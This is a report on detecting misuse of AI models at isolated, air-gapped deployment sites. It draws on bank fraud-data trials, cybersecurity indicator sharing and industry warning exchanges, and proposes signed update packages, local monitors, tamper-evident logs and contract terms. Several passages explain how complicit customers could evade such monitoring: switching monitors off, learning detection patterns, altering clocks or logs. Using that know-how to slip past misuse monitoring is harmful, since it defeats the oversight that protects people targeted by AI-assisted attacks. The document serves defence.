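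Based on Hertha's results, if the banks flagged 1% of 1.8 million accounts and were right 49% of the time, about 9,200 of the 18,000 flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. This would be acceptable if a flag led only to a careful investigation, but disastrous if the bank immediately closed the account.

The operating schemes have different safeguards. Before ending a customer relationship because of shared information, a bank in COSMIC must review the case itself and give the customer a chance to explain. The EU regulation similarly requires a bank to assess what it receives before acting on it. The American rules allow a bank to use shared information when deciding whether to open or keep an account, so they leave more to its judgment.

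A chance to explain is less useful if the bank can't tell the customer what it suspects. Banks generally aren't allowed to tell customers that they have reported them to the authorities, because a guilty customer could then move the money. Hertha's researchers also warn that feedback between banks and the payment system must not tip off people under investigation. An innocent customer may therefore have to answer vague questions without knowing what they are accused of.

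Encryption does not solve this problem either. Asif and colleagues acknowledge that someone who used their improved model for long enough could work out which accounts the banks had probably flagged. They could do this by training a second model without the banks' information and looking for payments that only the improved model marked as anomalous. The improved model has to reveal something about the flagged accounts because its added accuracy comes from their status.

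At isolated AI sites, the people at risk would often be employees and contractors. An engineer who maintained a product at 20 sites could lose all 20 jobs if one site wrongly suspected them and shared a warning. The harmless explanation might also be secret. For example, someone hired to test a hospital's security may have good reason to ask for password-stealing messages, but may have promised not to tell other clients about the work. A sensible rule would be to share the pattern first and the person's name only after an investigation.

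### What isolated AI sites would need

These trials and schemes depended on common identifiers, confirmed cases, legal permission, a central operator and a continuous connection, all of which isolated AI sites have only in part.

Common identifiers let banks recognise that two records concern the same account. Aurora's researchers made this easy by giving every institution the same data format and leaving no fields blank. Matching records is harder for real banks. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) reports that the US payments industry has plenty of fraud data but does not agree on what the data mean, and that a standards body has set up a forum to address this. Matching would be harder still for AI sites, since accounts at different sites have unrelated names and the only shared detail may be a stolen key or a fake login page. A government department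 that issues one identity number for all its sites could at least recognise a contractor who works at several of them.

Banks often learn which cases were real because victims complain. The pensioner will eventually notice the missing $9,000 and tell Bank A, which can then mark the payment as fraud. Someone who receives a password-stealing message usually doesn't know which model wrote it, so a report may never reach the site where the model runs. The lack of confirmed cases could make detection much harder. In Hertha, the payment system's models found 39% of illicit accounts when trained on confirmed cases, but only 6% when they had to look for unusual activity instead. Training on old cases helped even with new types of laundering, where the figures were 31% and 5%.

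A developer could supply some of the missing examples by building them from misuse of its hosted service and delivering them to isolated sites with the model. Hertha's researchers similarly suggest that a payment system without its own confirmed cases could begin with artificial ones or obtain real ones from banks, other organisations or the police. The isolated sites would still need to report what their own investigations find, because the misuse they face may differ from that on the hosted service and will change over time.

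Even banks, which already had a duty to look for money laundering, took years to get legal permission to share information. The laws behind section 314(b), COSMIC and the EU partnerships apply to financial crime, so they would not let a hospital send its employees' prompts to another hospital. For classified networks, the relevant authority would also have to approve each kind of information that leaves the network. The Dutch experience suggests settling these permissions before building a system that needs everyone's records.

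Banks often already have a central operator that could be used for detection. Payments between banks have to pass through a system such as Swift, whose operator can therefore see many of the connections. The developer of a hosted AI service is in a similar position, but when models run in isolated deployments, neither the developer nor any other company handles requests from all the sites. A defence department could take on the role for its own networks. Unrelated companies would have to create an operator and agree to trust it. Hertha suggests that the operator should return risk scores to the sites instead of making decisions for them.

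In another part of Swift's trial, participants checked shared intelligence about suspicious accounts in real time, which could let a bank stop a payment before the money leaves. Air-gapped sites can't exchange information this quickly. The laundering schemes in Aurora lasted at most 14 days, so if couriers exchanged data every 30 days, fewer than half of even the longest schemes would still be running at the time of an exchange. The others would be over before any site could receive a warning, although the sites could still use the records to find out who was involved.

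## What cybersecurity information sharing achieved

The evidence on information sharing in cybersecurity comes from real attacks, whereas the bank trials used artificial payments. Security teams mostly exchange indicators, which are traces of an attack that other organisations can look for, such as a domain name, a network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file.

### From one network to another

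Suppose a nurse receives one of the password messages from the first section and enters her password on a fake login page. The hospital's security team finds the page's domain name, the address of the server behind it, the nurse's name and the email that carried the link. Other organisations could use the domain name and server address to protect themselves.

The team writes the indicator in STIX, a standard format with labelled fields that security software can read. Another standard, TAXII, sets out how computers exchange these files. The hospital can send its file to an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where organisations in one industry exchange warnings. From there it may reach Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started in 2016. The hospital could also join AIS directly.

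AIS software checks the file for personal information and passes anything doubtful to an analyst, who removes details not directly related to the threat, such as the nurse's name. AIS also conceals which organisation sent the file. CISA can add a score that shows whether other sources support the warning, and AIS then distributes the indicator to participants' computers. A bank's software might collect it, check the score and set the bank's firewall to block the domain.

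CISA says this distribution happens in real time, although a file that needs human review presumably takes longer. The hospital also has to notice the theft before it can report it, and the attacker can use the same page against other organisations in the meantime.

The bank may receive little more than a suspicious domain name. Unless the hospital fills in more fields, the bank won't learn that the attacker posed as an IT department, so it can block this page but can't warn its employees about the next one.

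The indicator also goes stale, because blocking a domain protects nobody once the attacker has abandoned it. Blocking an old network address is worse, because it can cut off an innocent site that now uses the address. Some lists therefore drop each address after a fixed period, often 30 days and sometimes 90. A file's fingerprint never becomes wrong in this way, but an attacker can get a new one by altering the file slightly.

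### Legal protection and its lapses

A hospital's lawyers may object to sharing information because the hospital could be sued over what it discloses. Competitors that exchange information may also worry about antitrust law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies against both risks when they share indicators with the US government or with each other. Sharing is voluntary under the Act, which also exempts the shared information from disclosure rules.

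The Act's original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has not agreed on a long renewal. The protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, expires on December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long renewal to restrict officials' pressure on social media companies.

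Companies could still share information during the lapses, but the Act did not protect new sharing. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange warnings. He told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The Alliance's members had already decided to share and had arrangements for it, so they were probably the least likely to stop. A coalition of 35 business groups argues that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty.

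Legal protection was not enough to keep organisations in AIS, which lost about two thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024, while the Act was in force.

The Act's coverage of AI misuse is less certain. Daniel thinks its definitions could extend to much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add distillation attacks. These don't look much like break-ins, because attackers ask a model ordinary questions through accounts on a service open to customers. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November 2026 that experts see uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

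### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), an internal watchdog, has reviewed AIS repeatedly. The figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The indicator totals also include defensive measures, which are ways of detecting or blocking a threat.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
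|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators depended mainly on a few large contributors. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that sharing fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 came from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The totals combine separate collections, so they probably count many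 indicators twice.

Sharing more indicators did not necessarily improve protection. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports feedback from three federal and five other participants, who generally found that the indicators lacked the context they needed to act, such as why an address was dangerous or whether it was still in use. Some indicators pointed to harmless sites and set off false alarms. The reviewers blamed too few data fields and too few staff, among other causes. They also could not confirm how many indicators AIS had shared, because CISA's documentation was incomplete and contradictory.

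CISA released a new version of AIS in March 2022, with more fields for context and the score that the bank's software checked in the example. Participants have since told CISA that the volume of indicators bothers them less than the difficulty of finding ones relevant to their industry. For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their opinions. Ten replied, all of them private organisations, and they found AIS useful. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since participants who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

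Running AIS costs about $1 million a month, which came to more than $110,000 per participant in 2024. The cost per beneficiary is lower, because many organisations receive the same indicators through a sector centre or a commercial product. The Record reported that an earlier review criticised CISA for missing information about the programme's funding.

CISA had less success sharing classified indicators. Through a separate programme, it shared 2,315 with a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024, after concluding that the likely benefits did not justify the cost of technology and staff. A group of classified AI sites could face similar costs.

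### How much of the threat a feed covers

Many organisations also subscribe to threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. Some are free, and others cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. For *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of network addresses and eight of file fingerprints every hour for almost eight months in 2017 and 2018.

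Most indicators appeared in only one feed. In feeds about scanning, in which a computer contacts many others in search of a weakness, 73% of addresses appeared in only one feed. The share was 88% in feeds about password guessing and more than 97% in the other four categories. The feeds of file fingerprints also had almost nothing in common. The largest had more than 944,000 fingerprints and shared a negligible number with the other seven.

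Little overlap could mean that each feed specialises, or that all of them miss most attacks. To find out which, the researchers compared the feeds that list scanners with a fuller record of scanning, from a monitoring system at the University of California, San Diego. The system watches more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses, where scanners are easy to spot because there is little ordinary traffic. In three months, it recorded scanning from 20.7 million addresses. All nine scanning feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them. Even among the most active scanners, those that contacted at least 10,000 of the monitored addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10%.

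The feeds were much better at avoiding false entries than at finding scanners. About 85% of the addresses they listed also appeared in the university's record. But a few wrong entries can do a lot of damage if a firewall blocks everything on the list, and some feeds included addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing.

The feeds were also slow. A typical scanner appeared in most feeds one to three days after the university's system first recorded it, and in one feed almost nine days after. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from 2016, many feeds had very different volumes but overlapped just as little.

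Even expensive feeds can overlap very little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial providers, whose licences normally keep researchers out. One of the researchers got access by working as an intern at a customer. Both providers tracked the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.8% of the network addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file fingerprints for each group appeared on both providers' lists.

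When both providers reported the same indicator, the second did so on average more than a month after the first, though this average is based on only 44 shared indicators. The reported overlap is, if anything, an overestimate, because the researchers counted a match even when the two reports were almost a year apart.

### What low overlap implies

The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake also gives a rough estimate of what the two commercial providers missed. Ecologists mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in a second catch. If few carry marks, the lake must hold many more fish than either catch.

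Suppose each provider independently finds a share c of a group's indicators. Both find c² of them, and at least one finds 2c − c². The share of known indicators that appear on both lists is therefore

overlap = c² / (2c − c²) = c / (2 − c)

An overlap of 4.0% gives c ≈ 7.7%, and 2.5% gives c ≈ 4.9%. Each provider would have found about 5–8% of the indicators, and the two together about 10–15%. The true figures would be lower if both looked in the same obvious places, and higher if they served different customers and so saw different attacks.

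Low overlap also means one observer can't replace another. In the example with 4.0% overlap, a customer that gave up one of the two feeds would see about 8% of the indicators instead of about 15%. A developer that receives no records from an isolated site is in a similar position, because records from its other customers would contain few of the traces the site could have supplied.

Defenders can miss most indicators and still detect most operations. If an attacker uses 50 servers and defenders have a 5% chance of finding each one, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one. They can then study that server and look for the rest. But if the attacker registers a separate domain for each victim, blocking one domain protects only that victim.

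Feeds may overlap heavily because they copy each other. Bouwman and colleagues chose free feeds because others often reuse them, and 83% of the addresses in one also appeared in another. A security team that treats the two feeds as independent reports will be too confident in the addresses they share.

### Free riders, fear and trust

An organisation that shares an indicator does the work, and others get most of the benefit. Suppose the hospital spends an hour preparing its file and saves each of 104 other members five minutes. Those members save almost nine hours in total, but the hospital loses an hour. If every member considers only its own time, they all wait for someone else to share.

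Free riding could explain why AIS depends on one or two contributors, but it is probably not the only cause. Smaller agencies and companies told the inspector general that they lacked the staff to convert their reports into the required format. Some federal agencies believed they had nothing new to offer. AIS also hides who contributed what, which protects victims from embarrassment but prevents other members from rewarding contributors or pressuring those who only take.

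Members also worry about where their information will end up, and legal protection doesn't help with that. An attacker who reads a feed can see which servers defenders have discovered and replace them. Commercial providers vet their customers partly for this reason. Some federal agencies prefer to share only with other agencies, and others object to foreign participants.

This fear is reasonable in large groups. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a warning, a group of ten will leak it about 10% of the time and a group of 300 about 95% of the time.

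Another advantage of small groups is that members know what to expect from one another. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals whose organisations bought commercial feeds, nine of whom also used trusted sharing groups. The head of a threat intelligence team at an oil and gas company often got information from an industry network before the paid providers sent it. The drawback was that shared information could be less polished. An analyst at a bank explained that a colleague elsewhere might have time to send only a few indicators or a short note.

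But small groups can miss connections. Suppose 300 organisations are split into 30 groups of ten, and the five password messages reach five different organisations. If the attacker chose the victims at random, there is a 73% chance that no two are in the same group. Each affected group would then see only one odd message, just as an isolated site does, while a single group of 300 could compare all five.

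Sector centres are a compromise between the two. Their members have similar systems and often face the same attackers, so a warning is more likely to be relevant. A centre can also pass selected warnings to a larger network. An attacker who works across industries, such as the contractor with accounts at both a bank and a hospital, could still escape notice if the centres don't compare what they receive.

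### Where sharing helped

The inspector general's best example of success is the response to the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers tampered with updates to a widely used network management program. Organisations shared indicators, including details of the malicious software, which CISA and a military cyber unit used to analyse its variants and trace their origins. This improved the defence against later attacks, but by then the attackers had broken into many of their targets.

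Banks have found a narrower use that can prevent losses directly. Two of the people Bouwman and colleagues interviewed described buying lists of stolen payment cards from commercial providers, which can get them from criminal markets where banks cannot buy. The bank can then block each card before a thief uses it. It needs little context to act, because it controls the card and the right response is obvious. A stolen API key is similar, because its owner can cancel it without knowing who took it.

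Most indicators are harder to act on and take up analysts' time. The head of a security team at an internet provider said that one commercial feed had negative value because most of its alarms were false. An analyst at a bank tended to ignore a trusted group that emailed constantly but read messages from another that wrote twice a year. Many interviewees seemed content to miss some threats if the remaining warnings were worth reading. This is sensible for a busy team, but it favours quiet sources whether or not they are thorough.

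### Which warnings stayed useful

Li and colleagues compared 43 address feeds in 2018 with the same feeds two years earlier. Almost every feed of addresses in botnets (networks of hijacked computers) had completely changed, but three feeds of servers that criminals use to control malicious software still shared more than 40% of their entries with the old lists. Attackers can probably replace a hijacked computer more easily than a server that their software depends on. But poor maintenance may explain some of the difference, because one of the three feeds removed almost nothing during the later study.

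Descriptions of how attackers work should stay useful longer than either. An attacker can change an address in minutes, but changing a method may require new software, new training or a different kind of victim. Neither study measured how long such descriptions remain useful, so this is an inference from how hard they are to evade. The interviews offer some indirect support. All 14 professionals valued information that helped them understand a threat, and ten received written reports as well as lists of indicators. They used these reports to block known attackers, plan defences, train employees and decide which alarms to investigate first.

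The same difference appears in AI misuse. The Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 accounts could replace any of them quickly, so a list of them would soon have been out of date. But the operator's program always made its requests in the same format. A site that received a description of this format a month late could still search its logs for it, and would find the operator under any account name until someone rewrote the program.

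## Getting warnings into and out of isolated sites

An isolated site can use a description of the Bangladeshi operator's fixed format only if someone delivers it. AI developers already exchange such warnings, but mostly with each other and with governments. Moving a warning between a developer and a customer's closed network requires a separate procedure.

### What AI developers share with one another

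The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats (such as likely attackers and their indicators), and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include detecting misuse.

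Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says its information-sharing agreement has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't give the number of warnings sent, accounts banned or attacks stopped. It plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies next.

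The agreement may not cover all coordinated misuse. The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, so the five password messages, written through authorised accounts, might not qualify. Distillation apparently does, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to share information about it, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The companies do not appear to have published figures on what this cooperation has stopped.

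In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a public warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests over several developers, clouds and resellers so that no single provider sees the whole campaign. The agencies urged American AI companies to compare activity across developers, clouds and resellers. That is sound advice, but the advisory does not create a place to make the comparison. It is marked TLP:CLEAR, which lets anyone share it, so a courier could carry it into any isolated site.

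The US government also plans a permanent centre for exchanging warnings about AI security. President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026, a senior CISA official still did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

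A different US group, announced in July, brings AI developers together with operators of essential services such as hospitals and energy networks. Its members share information about software vulnerabilities that AI has found, not about cases of misuse, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reports that CISA has been missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller that CISA's absence could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators, some of whom are likely customers for isolated models.

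Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that government and industry have no established channel for communicating about biological misuse, and adds that knowledge of how hostile groups try to acquire dangerous AI abilities remains highly classified. Some classified sites may therefore have better warnings than the developers of the models they run, but be unable to send them.

The most recent commitment is the Paris Call, signed on November 9, 2026, by the leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories promised rapid alerts and timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control over AI, and early signs of serious harm. But they agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation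 would help, and it is too early to expect results. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Google, Amazon and Meta, half of the Frontier Model Forum's members, are not listed as signatories.

### Carrying a warning in

Suppose a developer discovers the operation behind the five password messages on its hosted service and wants its air-gapped customers to look for it. A careful delivery would have six steps:

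1. The developer puts an updated classifier, a list of known misuse patterns and some test examples into one package. It signs the package with a secret key.
2. An employee of the site downloads the package on a connected machine. Software there checks the signature with a matching public key, which the site received when it first installed the model.
3. The site's security team inspects the package. It can read the patterns, but nobody can tell what a classifier does by reading its weights. The team therefore runs the old and new classifiers side by side on a separate machine and compares what they flag.
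4. Someone carries the package across on a drive or sends it through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.
5. The site installs the package and keeps the previous version in case the new one causes trouble.
6. The site searches its stored logs again, using the new classifier and patterns.

The signature gives more protection than the checksum described in the first section. Someone who swaps the file on a drive can also swap a checksum stored beside it, but cannot produce a valid signature without the developer's secret key. An attacker could still remove the latest patterns by delivering an old package with a genuine signature. The software should therefore reject older versions unless, for example, two administrators approve.

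In a common type of data diode, the outer half has a light transmitter and the inner half has only a receiver. The inner half cannot report a damaged file, so the outer half usually sends everything more than once. The site can receive packages every day without opening a path for its secrets to leave.

Antivirus software has used a similar procedure for decades. An administrator downloads the vendor's latest list of malicious files on a connected computer, checks it, and carries it to the isolated network. The software can then scan files already there, and sometimes finds an infection that arrived before the vendor knew about it. The last step of the AI procedure works the same way and may find password messages that nobody thought suspicious at the time.

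An antivirus program usually looks for files that have no legitimate use, but a request for a password message may come from a hospital's training department. If each of 100 patterns matches one harmless request in a million, a search of a million stored requests will produce about 100 false matches. Someone has to read them, so the developer should say which patterns are most urgent and what an innocent match looks like.

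One advantage of receiving updates a few days after everyone else is that a site can skip the faulty ones. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

### Getting a report out

A report leaving an isolated site has to pass people whose job is to stop information from getting out. The process starts when a local monitor flags a request and a reviewer decides that it is probably misuse. The customer then removes its secrets from the report, an authorised person approves the release, and someone carries it off the site.

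For the password message, the hospital would remove the employee's name, its own name and any details of its internal systems. It could keep the wording of the request, the address of the fake login page and the date, which another site could search for. If the request had concerned a classified programme, the customer might have to remove so much that only "attempted password theft" remained, which would not help anyone find related cases.

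A standard form makes approval easier. If a form has ten fields with 20 choices each, one completed form can carry only

10 × log₂(20) ≈ 43 bits

of information, about as much as five typed characters. A dishonest employee could smuggle out very little in it, so a reviewer could approve it quickly. But the form has no way to describe a new kind of attack. For that, the site needs a short written description, which someone can print, check and retype on a connected computer so that nothing hidden in the original file gets out.

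The customer should also state who may see the report. The scheme behind the TLP:CLEAR label also has stricter levels, and the strictest limits information to the individual recipients. For example, a customer could let its developer warn other isolated sites but not other developers.

This procedure works only for requests that a reviewer already finds suspicious. Few sites would put a message as ordinary as the password one through a security review, so it would usually not leave the site.

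### How long a warning takes

If each site sends reports and receives packages once a month each, a report waits 15 days on average for the next outgoing transfer, and the resulting warning waits another 15 on average for the next delivery to a second site. The total wait averages 30 days and can reach 60, even if every other step takes no time.

Imagine a three-week operation, about as long as the ShinyHunters intruders used one stolen key, that starts at several isolated sites on the same day. If the two transfer schedules are unrelated, the chance that a warning arrives within t days, for t up to 30, is

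t² / (2 × 30²)

With t = 21, the second site has only about a 25% chance of receiving a warning before the operation ends, even if the first site flags the operation on its first day. If the first site flags it at a random time during the three weeks, the chance is about 8%.

| Transfers | Mean wait | Worst wait | Warning arrives in time if the first site flags the operation on day one | Warning arrives in time if it does so at a random time |
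|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly in both directions | 30 days | 60 days | 25% | 8% |
| Monthly out, daily in | 15.5 days | 31 days | 68% | 33% |
| Weekly in both directions | 7 days | 14 days | 100% | 67% |
| Daily in both directions | 1 day | 2 days | 100% | 95% |

Daily deliveries through a data diode would help considerably, and they are easier to approve than faster reports because nothing leaves the site. The customer's review and the developer's work also add delay. If they take ten days in total, the chance that a warning arrives in time falls from 25% to about 7% in the first row, but is still 91% with weekly transfers.

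The site that sent the report may wait longer for an answer than other sites. If one courier visits each month to collect reports and deliver packages, the answer cannot arrive until the visit after the report is collected, so the average wait is 45 days.

A site that receives a warning late can still find out who was involved and what they obtained, if it still has the logs. If the first site noticed the operation on its last day and both transfers took as long as possible, a second site would receive the warning 81 days after the operation began. Ten days of human work would extend that to 91 days. Isolated sites with monthly transfers should keep logs for more than three months. If they kept them for only 30 days, the minimum under Anthropic's system for connected customers, they might delete all the relevant logs before the warning arrived.

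### What a site can do alone

A site can respond to misuse by its own users without waiting for a courier. It can run a pooled monitor like the one Brown and colleagues built. The monitor could catch a group of employees working together or one employee who spreads an attack over several accounts, but not the contractor who makes one request at each of 20 sites.

The site also knows which people work together, which a developer usually has to infer. Suppose a site has 1,000 users and accepts a 1% chance of any false alarm in a given week. That week, the suspicion scores of four employees of one contractor each rise by two standard deviations. If the site tests every user separately, it has less than a 5% chance of flagging even one of the four. If it instead adds up the scores for each of 40 known teams, one of which is these four people, it has about a 70% chance of flagging that team.

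The monitor could also watch for some of the signs the three US agencies recommend, such as a new account that immediately runs at maximum volume. This could reveal an employee who collects answers in bulk through a single account.

The customer should name the people who will read the alerts, and a deputy for each, so that alerts don't sit unread in a shared inbox. At least one reviewer should report to someone outside the department that uses the model most, since a manager may be reluctant to investigate a valued employee or themselves. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a site with 20,000 requests a week would get about ten flags, which would take less than two hours to review at ten minutes each.

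Reviewers also need logs that nobody can quietly change. One method is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on all the earlier entries. If eᵢ is the latest entry and hᵢ₋₁ the previous fingerprint, the new one is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where H is a public formula for which it is impractical to find two inputs with the same result. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint and every later one change.

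An administrator with full control could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the site should regularly give the latest one to an outsider, such as an auditor. It is about 64 characters long and does not expose the text of the log. If the site's log later produces a different fingerprint for the same date, the auditor knows someone has changed it. This does not help if the administrator switches off logging before making a request, although an unexplained gap might be visible.

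### What a contract can require

The developer cannot check from a distance whether a site does any of this. It can write the duties into the contract, as Google does with some of its rules on security and updates. Five kinds of clause could partly make up for what the developer cannot see:

- *Customer vetting.* Before delivery, the developer checks who owns the organisation, what it wants the model for and how it screens its staff. Repeating the check at each renewal would catch changes of ownership.
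- *Audits.* An inspector visits, confirms that the monitor is running and examines the logs without taking them away.
- *Incident reports.* The customer must report defined kinds of misuse within a set time.
- *Update deadlines.* The customer must install each package within, say, 30 days.
- *Expiring licences.* The model stops working on a certain date unless the customer installs a new signed licence file.

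Auditors should bring a fresh copy of the monitoring software and run it on the whole log rather than rely on a random sample. If an operation made 20 of the million requests in a year's log, a random sample of 10,000 would have only an 18% chance of including any of them.

The wording of the reporting duty also matters. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions of an incident produce so many reports that they hide the important ones, while vague definitions lead each organisation to report different things. It also expects companies to share less if doing so creates further legal duties. A contract could therefore require reports of confirmed serious cases and protect customers who volunteer weaker suspicions. It could also require a monthly statement even when there is nothing to report, which would distinguish customers that found nothing from those that failed to report.

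A licence that expires every 90 days lets the developer suspend access, but only slowly. If the developer decides to cut off a customer at a random point in that period, the model keeps running for another 45 days on average, which is far too long to stop a three-week operation. The customer could also set back the computer's clock, so the software would need a clock that the customer's administrators cannot change. Customers who already fear a remote shutdown would object, because a late courier could leave a hospital without its model in an emergency. A long grace period or a limited emergency mode would reduce that risk, but would also give dishonest customers more time to misuse the model.

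### Honest, careless and complicit customers

An honest customer wants to find misuse and has the staff to do so. A careless customer doesn't want to hide anything, but it installs updates late and leaves alerts unread. A complicit customer's leaders take part in the misuse or protect those who do. The table shows how each measure would probably work with each type of customer.

| Measure | Honest customer | Careless customer | Complicit customer |
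|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming warnings | Finds known operations, often late | May install the package but never search old logs | Learns which patterns to avoid |
| Outgoing reports | Shares confirmed cases | Shares few cases | Shares nothing, or misleading cases |
| Local pooled monitor | Catches some operations within the site | Produces alerts that nobody reads | Can switch it off |
| Named reviewers | Investigate alerts | Fall behind, but an auditor knows whom to ask | Can protect the operation |
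| Protected logs | Preserve evidence | Preserve evidence until someone looks | Can reveal edits, but not requests that nobody logged |
| Vetting | Adds cost and delay | May expose weak security before delivery | May stop a known offender |
| Audits | Find honest mistakes | Find neglected alerts and old software | May find gaps, especially on a surprise visit |
| Reporting duties | Set out what to report | Help if silence has consequences | Easy to ignore |
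| Update deadlines | Have little effect | Help if the developer demands proof | Can install updates without using them |
| Expiring licences | Risk an accidental shutdown | Force regular contact | Can end access within months |

Contracts probably make the most difference with careless customers. A developer could withhold the next licence file until it received the monthly statement, the current log fingerprint and proof that the site had installed the latest package. A customer with nothing to hide would find it easier to comply than to lose the model. The developer would still need an audit to find out whether anyone reads the alerts, because the proof shows only that the package is installed.

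Warnings can even help a complicit customer, because its leaders can read the list of patterns and learn what the developer knows. The developer could instead train the classifier to recognise the most sensitive patterns and leave them off the list. But honest customers would then have to install a classifier without knowing exactly what it detects. The Pentagon, for example, would be unlikely to accept that.

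Government customers may refuse to let a developer audit them, as the Pentagon's reaction to a single question from Anthropic suggests. They might more readily accept an inspector general, like the one that reviewed Automated Indicator Sharing. With the right security clearance, the inspector could run the monitoring software on the complete logs and tell the developer only whether the customer had kept to the contract. The developer would have to rely on the inspector being independent of the leaders under investigation.
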